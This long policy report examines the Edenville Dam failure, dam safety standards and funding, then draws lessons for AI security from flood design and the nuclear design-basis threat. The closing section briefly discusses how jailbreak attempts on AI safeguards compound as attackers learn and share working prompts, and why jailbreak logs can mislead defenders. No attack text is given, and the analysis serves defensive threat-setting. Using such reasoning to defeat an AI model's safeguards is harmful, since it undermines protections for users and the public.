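The builders' specification called for compacted layers of earth. Construction photographs show no compaction equipment, and engineers mentioned settling and cracking on the east side in letters from 1925. The slope there was also steeper than the design allowed.

Consultants had analysed stability at only two places along the dam, neither on the eastern embankment. In 1993 FERC asked for more drilling because the embankments were so long. A new consultant agreed and recommended a programme of borings for the summer of 1995. France and colleagues found no evidence that anyone carried it out. The same consultant's reports in 2000 and 2005 left the recommendation out, and they could find no explanation.

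A review group came closer to foreseeing the failure in 2005, when it listed fifteen ways the dam might fail, including an embankment collapse with the lake above its historical levels. The group ruled this out based on a 1991 stability calculation, and neither of the next two reviews reconsidered that decision. In 2010 consultants studying earthquake risk drilled two holes very close to where the dam would later fail. They found loose sand but judged any likely earthquake too weak to matter.

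In 2001, an engineer at another firm identified static liquefaction as a danger at Secord Dam, upstream of Edenville. He had recently finished a doctorate under an expert on the subject. Four years later a different firm disputed the finding, and nobody reinforced the dam to address the danger. The Edenville investigators therefore avoided claiming that identifying the mechanism would have been enough to prevent the failure.

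When the investigators ran an ordinary stability calculation on the section of embankment that failed, using the earlier consultants' soil assumptions, the section fell short of FERC's minimum for stability. The remedy would have been to flatten the slope or bank extra earth against it. The owners could afford this and had already done similar work along about 30% of the embankment. It would likely have prevented the collapse, even though nobody would have been designing against static liquefaction.

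### The extreme flood and the lesser one

The investigators reached two conclusions about the PMF rule that are in tension. They concluded that attention to the extreme flood kept engineers from noticing the danger of a lesser one, but also that a spillway able to pass an extreme flood would almost certainly have prevented the failure.

The first conclusion is partly about how engineers calculate a PMF. They assume a storm of perhaps 20 inches, which in Michigan would normally come in the warmer months, so frozen ground has little effect on the calculation. Anyone studying ordinary floods could have seen the risk from frozen ground. In April 2014 a small dam just outside Edenville's catchment overtopped when a 25- to 50-year rainfall ran off frozen ground and produced at least a 200-year flood. But the engineers at Edenville focused mostly on whether the dam met the rule and paid less attention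 to how far short it fell.

"About half the PMF" (probable maximum flood) became a reassuring description of the spillways because nobody knew how often such a flood would come, which is much the same reason engineers object to percentage standards in general. The description was also wrong, since with the gates open 7 feet, the spillways could pass about 18,100 cubic feet per second before water reached the lowest point of the crest. That is 32% of the lowest PMF estimate and 16% of the 113,400 cubic feet per second that consultants calculated in 2021, after the May 2020 storm had raised the estimates.

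A more useful number was available. The 2005 review group recorded that the spillways could pass roughly a 200-year flood, which has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in any year. It listed this as a reason to think overtopping "less likely". Over the 42 years from the 1978 inspection to the failure, however, the chance of at least one larger flood would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴² ≈ 0.19

or about 19%. This is only an illustration. It assumes the same chance every year, and a later analysis that supported the 0.5% figure assumed gates open about 9 feet, so the real chance of overtopping was higher. The dam also failed before it overtopped, which means that a somewhat smaller flood was enough. Still, a one-in-five chance of overtopping a dam above a city is hard to describe as low, and one regulator told the investigators that the spillway capacity was "robust".

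A spillway built for the probable maximum flood (PMF) would have kept the lake well below the level it reached in May 2020, and the weak embankment would probably have held. A demanding standard can therefore protect against some mistakes that nobody has found. But a much larger flood would have raised the lake against the same loose sand, and the dam could have collapsed even if it complied with the rule on paper. The flood calculation is based on the assumption that the embankment will stand until the water reaches the top.

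The two conclusions are compatible if one separates dams that meet the standard from dams that don't. The probable maximum flood was a good target for a new spillway at Edenville but a poor guide to how urgently the existing dam needed work, because the dam would have failed the standard whether it could pass a 200-year flood or a 20,000-year one.

### Why revocation reduced no risk

Revoking the licence left the river, the embankment and the spillways unchanged, but it stopped power generation at Edenville. That generation had supplied at least half the revenue from the four dams, so the four together could now be expected to run at a loss. FERC (2020) recorded that the company had to disable the generating equipment permanently. This also closed off a flow of up to 2,000 cubic feet per second through the powerhouse. France and colleagues estimated that this flow could have lowered the lake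 by up to 0.8 feet during the flood, which might or might not have been enough to prevent the failure.

Boyce Hydro had warned in March 2018 that revocation would be self-defeating because it would remove the money for the spillways. The company was right about the money, but by then it had held the licence for 14 years without building the spillways. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC denies stay hydro project license termination* (2018) reports that two lake associations and the Gladwin County board joined the company in asking FERC to suspend its order. FERC refused because they had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm beyond economic loss.

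FERC's other options were not much better. Fines would have taken money from an owner that already had too little. The investigators calculated that lowering the lake by about 6 to 8 feet, to the spillway crest, would have reduced its peak in May 2020 by only 0.2 feet, because the lake would have refilled so fast. Draining it completely would have helped, but the low-level outlets didn't work. FERC could order an owner to breach a dam, or cut a controlled opening in it, only in an emergency.

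Revoking a dam's license can leave that dam worse off, as it did at Edenville, even if it deters other owners from breaking safety rules. One can still defend revocation as a way to keep the rules credible, because other owners have less reason to comply if one owner can avoid a rule indefinitely by claiming it can't afford to. Only about 1% of the dams FERC regulated had too little spillway capacity, which suggests that its pressure usually worked.

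With hindsight, the investigators thought FERC should have kept the licence in force and worked with both Boyce Hydro and the Four Lakes Task Force, a local body that was arranging to buy the dams. FERC's policy was to deal only with the licence holder, so the task force could not make its case to FERC. The course the investigators favoured probably still wouldn't have produced a new spillway by May 2020. Its main benefit that spring would have been a working powerhouse.

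### Who benefited and who paid

The dams' most valuable product was the lakes, but the dams' owner, Boyce Hydro, could not charge for them. Lakefront residents had higher property values and a place to boat, and the counties collected more property tax, but none of them had to contribute to the dams' upkeep. The utility that bought the electricity paid Boyce Hydro about 10% less than comparable Michigan producers received on average, a difference of roughly $200,000 a year. People downstream bore most of the risk and gained little from the arrangement.

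Before the failures, the task force had budgeted about $40 million, from grants and annual fees on lakefront property, to buy all four dams and bring them up to standard. Afterward, it was willing to spend more than $200 million to restore the lakes. The full spillway upgrade at Edenville would have cost at most 5% of that amount. The community could therefore have raised the money for the upgrade, but FERC's orders applied only to the company, which could not raise it.

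France and colleagues suggested that those who benefit from a dam should pay for it roughly in proportion to their benefit. The counties could have bought the dams decades earlier, or the residents could have shared the costs with a private owner. Neither had much reason to offer money while they could use the lakes for free. They organised in 2018, within months of FERC's proposal to revoke the licence, because they feared losing the lakes. The threat of revocation seems to have helped more than the revocation itself.

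### What the investigators proposed

When a dam falls short of its standard, the investigators want regulators to base the urgency of repairs on the calculated risk and to consider staged upgrades in the meantime. Boyce Hydro had a 2016 design for an extra spillway that would have cost roughly $1.6 million. It would have carried about 5,600 cubic feet per second, increasing the spillway capacity available in May 2020 by about 30%. The investigators thought it plausible that some partial upgrade would have prevented the failure.

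FERC had accepted the idea of interim spillways in 2014, but Boyce Hydro built none. The company blamed low power prices and a dispute with state agencies that used up its savings and delayed permits. An owner has less to do at once under a staged requirement, but the regulator still needs a way to enforce it.

The investigators also proposed full design reviews for state-regulated high-hazard dams. Reviewers would check the original drawings, construction records and calculations rather than rely on earlier reviewers' conclusions. Six five-yearly reviews at Edenville were supposed to do this, but they mostly updated the previous review. FERC had already tightened its own rules after the 2017 spillway incident at Oroville Dam in California. Most states still relied on physical inspections, which could not have revealed loose sand inside an embankment. If a state couldn't afford both, the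 investigators would accept fewer inspections in exchange for proper reviews.

The investigators' most forceful proposal was that every dam regulator should be able to order a breach when the risk is unacceptable and the owner cannot or will not reduce it. The regulator should also have the power and money to do the work itself. An order to breach Edenville would have met fierce local opposition, and the investigators thought the lakes were worth far more than the dams cost to maintain. They saw the power partly as a way to involve the people who benefit from a lake, since those who expect to lose it may decide to pay for its dam.

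Michigan already had the power to order a breach, but it regulated Edenville for only 20 months and needed most of that time to establish that the dam did not meet the half-PMF rule. When the dam collapsed three months later, the department was still evaluating it and had not yet developed a basis for considering a breach. A regulator with this power also needs to decide in advance what evidence would justify using it, or it may spend the available time on studies.

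### The courts and the new bills

Boyce Hydro filed for bankruptcy ten weeks after the failure. In 2023 the state won a federal judgment of nearly $120 million against Lee Mueller, who had run the dam. According to the State of Michigan's *Michigan Court of Claims dismisses lawsuit against State over Edenville Dam failure* (2026), the court held that Mueller had not told the state what he believed about the dam's vulnerability. It also noted that the company never built a planned cutoff wall, an underground barrier that would probably have prevented the failure. The state was a party to the case, but its account seems to conflict with the investigators' view that nobody had recognised the weakness.

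Property owners also sued the state, arguing that it had in effect taken their property through its handling of the lake level. An appeals court let the claims proceed in 2023 (Insurance Journal, *Property Owners Win Key Ruling Against State of Michigan*, 2023). On 23 April 2026, Judge James Redford of the Court of Claims ruled for the state. He found that days of rain and a 100-year flood had caused the disaster, not the lake level the state had authorised (White, *Michigan is off the hook in lawsuit over 2020 dam collapse*, 2026). He also held that negligent licensing and enforcement did not amount to taking property, according to the Miami Herald. One of the law firms representing about 2,000 property owners plans to appeal (Interlochen Public Radio, *'Fight is far from over' law firm plans to appeal Edenville Dam*, 2026). If the ruling stands, owners in Michigan will find it hard to use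 this kind of claim against a regulator that was slow to act on a known deficiency.

Michigan's legislature considered stronger dam safety rules in 2021 and passed nothing. It returned to them after floods in April 2026 in which five dams failed, according to WCMU's *State officials push for dam safety legislation following mass flooding* (2026). In early July 2026, both chambers voted for bills that would require high-hazard dams to pass the full PMF. The news site Bridge Michigan reported that the versions differed on registration fees and on how to share authority over hydropower dams with FERC, so neither was law yet.

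Bridge Michigan also wrote that the state's low standards played a key role in the 2020 disaster. That seems too strong, because Edenville had been under the full PMF rule for decades before Michigan took over, and the state's weaker rule applied for less than two years. Raising the standard would put other Michigan dams in roughly the position Edenville was in before 2018, unless their owners can pay for the work.

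The bills address this by requiring owners to prove they can afford to maintain their dams. State of Michigan's *Planning to hold back dam disasters* (2026) adds that the proposals would create an emergency fund and a grant programme. The budget lawmakers approved in July included $4 million for emergency repairs and $5 million for state-owned dams, with another $20 million expected for a dam safety fund. The state's roughly 2,600 dams need an estimated $1 billion in repairs and upgrades.

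## Why many dams stay below the standard

Much of what went wrong at Edenville is common at American dams. Thousands are old and have owners with little money and regulators who struggle to inspect them all.

### The repair backlog

The United States has nearly 17,000 high-hazard dams. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) reports that 2,522 of them, about 15%, were in poor or unsatisfactory condition in 2025.

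The second figure is based on dams' condition ratings, not on whether they can pass their design flood. *The Cost of Rehabilitating Dams in the U.S.* (2025), from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, gives the definitions of these ratings. A dam is rated "poor" if it has a deficiency under loads that may realistically occur, or if engineers know too little to rule one out. A dam that would get into trouble only in a rare or extreme flood can still be rated "fair". A high-hazard dam could therefore be unable to pass the PMF and not appear among the 2,522.

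ASDSO's *$209.6 Billion Needed to Rehabilitate Nation's Non-Federal Dams* gives the newest cost estimate, which includes $48 billion for the most critical dams. The total was $34 billion in 2003, $75.7 billion in 2022 and $157.5 billion in 2023. The jump in 2023 reflects a change in the association's method more than a year of deterioration. The association now sorts dams by height, age and condition, then applies typical costs from more than 500 real projects. For a dam between 25 and 50 feet high, at least 50 years old and in poor or unsatisfactory condition, the typical cost is about $6.2 million, so the $5 million to $10 million that Edenville needed was not unusual.

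The backlog also grows because regulators are looking harder for deficiencies. An official at California's Division of Safety of Dams told CalMatters (2024) that the state was finding deficiencies faster than owners could address them. A rising count of deficient dams is therefore weak evidence that dams are getting more dangerous. The rise in failures and emergency interventions is more worrying. Brian Graber of American Rivers, a group that campaigns for dam removal, told ASCE that these had increased from an average of 3 a year in 1994–2003 to 76 a year in 2014–2023. Better reporting may explain some of that increase, but probably not all of it.

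### Exemptions for old dams

Several states hold every dam built before a certain date to a weaker standard, a practice known as grandfathering. This avoids expensive upgrades, and a cut-off date requires no analysis, but a dam's age does not make the people below it any safer. John Moyle, a former head of New Jersey's dam safety office, told ASCE that engineers designed many dams now over 50 years old for only a 100-year storm.

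Vermont's dams are 89 years old on average. After heavy rain in July 2023, state inspectors assessed 400 of them and found that water had overtopped 57, that 50 had notable damage and that five had failed, according to ASCE's *2025 Infrastructure Report Card* (2025). The results give some idea of how dams built to old standards cope with a severe storm, although these dams did not necessarily have legal exemptions.

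FEMA wants states to end blanket exemptions and decide case by case. Its guidance gives three situations in which an old dam should get a new design flood:

- The dam needs significant modifications anyway.
- The risk to people downstream exceeds commonly accepted levels.
- The original design flood was too small even by the guidelines, flood data or engineering practice of its own time.

Outside these situations, an owner who tried in good faith to follow the rules then in force may not have to rebuild just because the rules or the flood estimate has changed.

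The first test makes sense for a builder, because enlarging a spillway costs less when contractors are already on site. It could also give an owner a reason to put off a major repair, since the owner would then have to pay for a larger spillway too. The second test comes closest to what the public cares about, but it requires a kind of risk estimate that few state agencies can afford.

### New houses below the dam

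A dam can also fall below the standard even if its owner changes nothing. The number of high-hazard dams has grown by 20% since 2012, and ASCE attributes most of the increase to new construction downstream. A dam in a higher hazard class must be able to withstand a larger design flood, so one new house in the area that a failure would flood can make a compliant dam deficient.

FEMA acknowledges that the extra spillway capacity often costs the owner a lot. The developer who built the houses and the county that approved them may pay nothing toward it. Owners in this position have the most sympathetic case for an exemption, but granting one would leave the new residents living below a dam designed without accounting for them.

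For new dams and old ones undergoing major work, FEMA suggests choosing a design that can be enlarged cheaply later. This does little for the thousands of dams already standing, where hazard creep is mostly a land-use planning problem. The dam regulator usually learns of new houses downstream only after they are built.

### Uneven oversight

States regulate about 70% of the country's dams, and federal agencies own or regulate another 5%. The rest have no regulator, according to ASDSO. Alabama had no dam safety programme until lawmakers created one in 2023 and 2024, and owners there can choose whether to take part.

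The average state has nine inspectors for about 1,700 regulated dams, or roughly 190 dams per inspector. Graber says most states cannot keep up with the inspection schedules in their own laws and that many offices are too overwhelmed to take enforcement action where it may be needed.

Federal agencies have similar trouble. The Natural Resources Conservation Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, helps local governments build and maintain small dams. *Watershed Dams* (2025), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the service had not consistently carried out its safety duties. GAO calculated that 32% of the significant- and high-hazard dams still within their evaluated lives were overdue for inspection in August 2024.

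Giving regulators more legal power doesn't necessarily bring dams up to standard. In 2017 California's legislature allowed the state to fine dam owners who broke safety rules, place liens on their property and restrict their reservoirs. *California's riskiest dams are closer to big cities than you think* (Becker, 2026) reports that by April 2026 state engineers had referred the owners of 44 dams for enforcement, but the state had not penalised any of them. In May 2026 the state auditor counted 57 dams in poor or unsatisfactory condition, more than in earlier counts.

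California is now revising its rules. Aquafornia's *California Water Commission approves updates to state dam safety regulations* (2026) reports that the commission approved the updates on 15 April, and the California Division of Safety of Dams' *Dam Safety Regulations* (2026) gave November as the planned adoption date. The package includes rules on administrative enforcement, but better enforcement rules would probably achieve little if the department remains unwilling to penalise anyone.

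### Owners who cannot pay

The department's reluctance is easier to understand given who owns the dams. Becker notes that California never required owners to save for repairs, which could cost $28 billion statewide. Many owners, Becker adds, probably couldn't have afforded the work even under threat of penalties. Nationally, private owners hold about 65% of dams. Many of these dams produce no income, and a significant number of their owners can't afford even to remove them, according to John Roche, president of ASDSO and a dam regulator in Maryland.

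About half the states offer grants or loans, but these are usually limited. After the Edenville dam failed, Michigan set up a fund for critical repairs and removals, but in March 2026 the fund needed reauthorisation from the legislature.

The main federal source of funding is a FEMA grant programme for high-hazard dams. Congress created it in 2016 and authorised up to $60 million a year, but it received nothing in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years. ASCE (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that the programme got $11.4 million in 2026. At the typical cost of $6.2 million per dam, that would pay for work on fewer than two dams of roughly Edenville's height.

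A 2021 infrastructure law gave this repair programme and FEMA's support for state regulators a combined $800 million, but Congress and the Department of Homeland Security redirected nearly half of it in 2024. By January 2026 the repair programme had awarded just over $71 million since 2019, and its legal authority was due to lapse that September, according to ASCE (2026). FEMA still ran a 2026 round, and in September International Water Power's *FEMA awards $18.8m for US dam safety* (2026) reported that two dam safety schemes had together awarded $18.8 million to states and territories.

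Many of the owners who most need the money can't apply for it. The August 2026 round was open to non-federal governments and nonprofit organisations (FEMA, 2026), so a company like Boyce Hydro would not have been eligible. The restriction is defensible, since few taxpayers would want to pay to rebuild a private company's dam, but people downstream remain at risk whether or not the owner deserves help.

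A government can instead buy the dam. In June 2026, Hawaii was completing its purchase of Wahiawā Dam on Oʻahu from the Dole Food Company (Ladao, 2026, *State finalizing acquisition of Wahiawā Dam*). A purchase settles who is responsible for the dam, but the new owner still has to make it safe. Two months later, with the reservoir high, officials told residents downstream to prepare for flooding and possible evacuation (Ikaika, 2026, *Wahiawa Dam warning prompts prep for possible flooding*).

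### Oroville's two regulators

Shortages of money and staff explain only part of the problem. Oroville Dam in northern California, the tallest in the country, belongs to the state's Department of Water Resources. FERC and the department's own Division of Safety of Dams had both inspected it for decades.

In February 2017 a hole opened in the main spillway's concrete chute, at a flow well below what the chute was supposed to carry. Operators reduced the flow to limit the damage. The lake then rose until it poured over the emergency spillway, a concrete sill above a bare hillside. The hillside eroded back toward the sill so quickly that authorities ordered nearly 200,000 people to leave. The sill held, but repairs cost more than $1 billion.

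An independent forensic team concluded in 2018 that the weaknesses dated from the spillway's design and construction in the 1960s. The concrete was thin where it passed over the drainpipes, and in places it rested on weathered rock. Cracks appeared above the drains soon after construction. Staff at first considered them unusual, but soon came to regard them as normal and kept patching them. Water later forced its way through cracks and joints, built up pressure underneath and lifted part of the slab.

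Both regulators could see the cracks, but to recognise the danger, someone would have had to compare them with the original drawings and geological records and ask whether the design had ever been sound. A visual inspection doesn't require this, so a second regulator who repeats the same kind of inspection adds less protection than one might hope.

Every five years, independent consultants inspect the larger and more hazardous dams that FERC regulates. Under a rule change FERC made in December 2021, every second inspection must be a comprehensive assessment, in which a team with expertise suited to the dam reviews its design, construction and past analyses, works out how it could fail, and estimates the risk. Ten years is a long time between such reviews, but it is much shorter than the roughly fifty years that Oroville's spillway went without an adequate one.

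ASDSO expects more thorough reviews to reveal more deficient dams. A regulator who adopts such reviews should have a plan for owners who learn, perhaps after decades of good reports, that their dams need work they can't afford.

### Reducing the risk in the meantime

Until a dam is fully upgraded, regulators can ask for cheaper measures. The most common are lowering the lake, partially enlarging the spillway, and improving the warning system.

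**A lower lake** puts less pressure on the dam, releases less water if the dam fails, and leaves room to store part of a flood. In 2024 California was restricting storage at 42 dams, which left up to 107 billion gallons of capacity unused, according to LAist. How much the extra room helps depends on the size of the flood. Suppose, with invented figures, that lowering a lake frees 10 million cubic metres, and a flood brings in 500 cubic metres per second more than the outlets can release. The lake will refill in

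10,000,000 ÷ 500 = 20,000 seconds

or about five and a half hours. This could be enough for a brief storm but would barely affect a flood that lasts three days. This is why a lower lake would have done so little at Edenville. A restriction is a better remedy for cracked concrete, or for an embankment that is unsafe at its everyday water level, than for a small spillway.

**A partial spillway upgrade** can remove most of the flood risk without meeting the standard. A dam that can pass only the 200-year flood has about a 9.5% chance of facing a larger one over 20 years. Enlarging the spillway to pass the 1,000-year flood cuts that chance to about 2%, which removes about four-fifths of the risk. Enlarging it further to pass a 100,000-year flood would cut the chance to 0.02%. FEMA therefore asks regulators to consider partial upgrades even where they decide not to enforce the full standard. The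 evidence for partial upgrades is mostly calculations like this one, because it is hard to identify the dams that would have failed without the work.

The evidence for **warning systems** is more direct. About 11,000 people evacuated before and during the Edenville flood, and nobody died. ASCE's report card credits an earlier exercise of the dam's emergency plan for the orderly evacuation, though the county emergency manager's decision to start early must also have helped. The flood still damaged more than 2,500 homes and other structures. Nearly 82% of state-regulated high-hazard dams had an emergency plan in 2024.

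All these measures can outlast the emergency that justified them. In 2022, San Diego was repairing Lake Hodges Dam, which was completed in 1918, and the city does not expect to replace it until the next decade. Rapidan Dam in Minnesota had several rounds of repairs from 2002, costing more than $6 million. A 2021 engineering report estimated that the remaining repairs would cost more than $15 million, and the dam was still in poor condition in 2023. In June 2024, during a roughly 100-year flood, the river broke through beside the dam and destroyed a power station.

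Each round of repairs can look reasonable because it costs less than a permanent fix and makes the dam somewhat safer, but it also makes the permanent fix seem less urgent. A deadline helps only if someone enforces it. At Edenville, for example, FERC ordered interim spillways without success.

How long an interim measure lasts may depend on who bears the inconvenience. Lowering a lake reduces a water supplier's storage and annoys people with docks, so somebody keeps asking when the repairs will be finished. A siren costs the owner little after installation, and the people who would have to evacuate usually have no say in the repair budget. A regulator therefore has more reason to set an expiry date for a warning system than for a lowered lake, and to settle at the start who will pay for the permanent repairs.

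## What carries over from floods to human attackers

Enlarging a spillway doesn't change the weather, so its benefit is fairly easy to calculate. But a thief who wants a model's weights may respond to a better firewall by bribing an employee. Anyone setting threat levels for AI therefore can't choose an attacker the way a dam engineer chooses a flood, but they can still specify one to defend against, as American nuclear regulators have done since the 1970s with mixed results.

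### Attackers respond to defences

The dam engineer's formula for the chance of at least one excessive flood in *n* years, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, works only if the years are independent. Attempts on a safeguard affect one another. If each jailbreak attempt had a 2% chance of success (an invented figure), thirty independent attempts would have a 45% chance of at least one success. But an attacker can learn from each refusal, and once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, the next person may need only one attempt. The developer can also learn from failed attempts, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 45%.

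The US Department of Homeland Security nevertheless adopted a formula much like the Bureau of Reclamation's annualised life loss:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting harm. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that multiplying the three ignores correlations among them. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains that they are correlated because attackers look for targets where vulnerability and consequences are high, so protecting one target changes the threat to the others. An analysis that leaves this out can overstate the benefit of protection if attackers switch to other targets, or understate it if some are deterred altogether.

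Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with invented records of two types of attack:

| Attackers | Successes by route A | Successes by route B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Route B is easier for both groups, and it looks safe in the bottom row only because elite attackers have hardly tried it. A defender who has only that row would strengthen route A. If the new defences sent everyone to route B, and each group's success rate there stayed the same, successful attacks would rise from 615 to about 1,029 out of 2,111. An AI developer could make the same mistake with its jailbreak logs, since a low success rate against a feature may just mean that skilled people haven't tried to attack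 it yet.

Publishing a risk estimate can also make it wrong. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker reads the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he picks the third.

Keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can do his own research. Suppose an attack on one port has a 60% chance of success and an attack on another has a 30% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect the first port heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both partially, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000. Protecting only the first port is better if the attacker always chooses it. But if he can find out beforehand whether an attack there would work, he will switch to the second port whenever it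 would fail. Protecting only the first port then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both saves 576,000.

Specialists disagree about how far to take this argument. Barry Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. The National Research Council reported that some experts still accepted attack probabilities for narrowly defined scenarios. The Council also thought game theory, the main alternative, wasn't ready for problems of realistic complexity.

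The argument seems strong enough to rule out a "1,000-year attacker" as the AI equivalent of the 1,000-year flood, but it is much weaker against estimating how often a *specified* attacker would succeed. The National Research Council considers vulnerability studies for terrorism little different in principle from those for natural hazards, since an engineer can test a wall against a blast much as against the wind. So the calculation of how a reservoir handles a given flood carries over reasonably well, but the flood frequencies don't. Dam regulators didn't always depend on those frequencies. For decades they used the probable maximum flood (PMF) as a required design standard without knowing its probability, or whether rainfall has an upper limit.

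### The nuclear design-basis threat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian nuclear plants and tells their owners what kind of attack to prepare for. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* says plants must defend against this design-basis threat "with high assurance". Nobody has to estimate how often such an attack will happen.

The public version is section 73.1 of the commission's regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*. For sabotage, it specifies:

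- a violent assault, a stealthy attack or a deception, by one group or several, through one entry point or many
- well-trained and dedicated attackers, with military skills, who know which equipment to hit and are willing to kill or die
- help from an insider, who may only pass on information or may disable alarms and join the fighting
- hand-held automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, incapacitating agents, and vehicles for use on land and water
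- an internal threat, a vehicle bomb on land or water, and a cyberattack.

The section has a separate, almost identical list for theft of nuclear material that could be used in a weapon. The sabotage list applies to power reactors and the theft list to certain fuel facilities, as a Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper explains. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the full requirements are stricter for facilities that hold weapons-usable material. The consequences of theft could be much greater, and a thief must also escape, which takes more capability than a suicidal saboteur needs. Dam regulators similarly match the load a dam must withstand to the harm its failure would cause.

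The public text omits the number of attackers and the size of the bomb. Those details are in orders that only plant owners and others with a need to know can read. The secrecy is understandable, but GAO noted that it kept the commission from easily reassuring the public that the threat was realistic or that plants could defend against it.

A rule for AI could probably be more public. Revealing that safeguards must stop a team with $20,000 and thirty days would help attackers little, though they could infer that a larger budget might succeed. A list of the jailbreaks that testers used would help them far more. Ee and colleagues want the industry to build databases of attack techniques, but for this reason they advise the databases' owners to consider strongly limiting public access.

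### Attackers the plants need not stop

The design-basis threat is less severe than the worst attack the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can imagine. Under the commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), plant owners need not protect against an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". Officials told GAO that the commission had been thinking of a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. The exemption is still in force, and the commission repeated it in its new rules for advanced reactors, under *Attacks and destructive acts* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

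The phrase "or other person" could cover many people, including al Qaeda, but the commission didn't read it that way when it revised the design-basis threat in 2003. It said instead that private guards could not reasonably be expected to defend against everything, and that the government was mainly responsible for defending against attacks from the air. It never defined what makes an attacker an enemy of the United States, so the industry could argue that certain weapons were signs of such an enemy. One commissioner gave the same reason for leaving two of those weapons out of the design-basis threat.

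An AI rule that exempted developers from defending against "state actors" would invite the same dispute. A government can hire criminals, and a security team usually can't tell during a break-in who is paying for it. A clearer rule would set the limit by the attacker's skill, money, time and access, whoever the attacker works for. The rule should also name the agency responsible for attackers above the limit. The nuclear commission at least coordinates with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the aviation regulator, although coordination doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop the attack.

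### How the commission raised the level after 2001

In April 2003 the commission increased the number of attackers, expanded the list of weapons and enlarged the vehicle bomb. Its staff based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells, reasoning that a larger group was more likely to be caught before it struck. They based the bomb on earlier vehicle bombs. The largest used in the United States, at Oklahoma City in 1995, was equivalent to 4,800 pounds of TNT.

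For each weapon, the staff asked who had used it, how often, against what kind of target, and whether the country was stable or in a civil war. Meteorologists face a similar question when they move a storm to a new catchment and have to judge whether it could have happened there. Both answers depend heavily on judgement, and the staff had very little intelligence specifically about nuclear plants.

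The method also tends to lag behind the attackers. The commission added vehicle bombs to the design-basis threat after the World Trade Center bombing and an intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993, and next revised it after the attacks of September 2001. Waiting for attackers to demonstrate a capability is tolerable if the first demonstration happens elsewhere or does limited damage, but it is a poor way to prepare for an engineered pathogen.

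Plants had until October 2004 to meet the new requirements. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, put the cost of security improvements since the 2001 attacks at more than $1.2 billion, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites.

The institute had also objected to the draft. It argued that one weapon would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete, and that another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year. The staff then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and removed several weapons. Officials told GAO they made these changes after further analysis of the intelligence, not because of the objections.

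GAO found that the process "created the appearance" that changes depended on what the industry considered feasible to defend against, though it didn't find that the industry had dictated the threat. To get the work done faster, the commission had asked the same staff to analyse the intelligence and collect the industry's comments at the same time.

The commissioners then removed two more weapons, although the staff had strong evidence for including them. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners had no written criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably handle. The Department of Energy used similar intelligence about the number of attackers, but its own design-basis threat included several weapons that the commission had left out.

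It is reasonable to consider cost, as the Bureau of Reclamation does openly when it declares further spending on a very safe dam uneconomic. But an outsider can't tell from the 2003 decision whether a weapon was left out because terrorists are unlikely to use it or because stopping it would be expensive. The reason matters because somebody else should be preparing for a weapon that was left out to avoid expense, whereas nobody needs to do anything about one that terrorists are unlikely to use.

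GAO recommended having a different office collect comments and writing explicit criteria for the commissioners. The commission moved industry feedback to other branches, according to a later GAO update. Officials resisted writing detailed criteria because such criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, which was largely the purpose of the recommendation.

Congress ordered a formal rulemaking in 2005. The resulting rule covered attacks from land, water and the internet, but not the air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. The commission dealt separately with aircraft attacks, which guards couldn't stop. Its *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* requires designers of new reactors to assess a crash by a large airliner and include features that limit the damage.

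### Mock attacks

A plant's written security plan is weak evidence that its guards can stop the specified attackers. The commission therefore runs force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack team tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. The team may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design-basis threat.

By 1998 the commission had tested 57 of 68 plants, and at 27 of those tested the guards failed to prevent a simulated meltdown, even though owners had improved security beforehand (Lyman, 2026, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*). Lyman, who works on nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, writes that the industry responded by pressing the commission to end the programme, which it did that summer.

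After 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested each site every three years instead of every eight, and Congress made the three-year cycle law in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). GAO auditors watched three of the new inspections. At one, a lapse in secrecy may have let the guards learn the scenario in advance. A later commission report found that guards had improved over the years, but the exercises still revealed weaknesses nobody could have spotted in the written plans.

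The commission is now giving up much of its role. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plant owners will run the exercises themselves after 2028, while the commission observes and still chooses the target. Another version of the article adds that staff had proposed two exercises per inspection, but the commissioners approved one. The commission will also stop labelling the results "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, a senior official at the commission, argues that owners know their plants best and that both sides will learn more if nobody is worried about winning.

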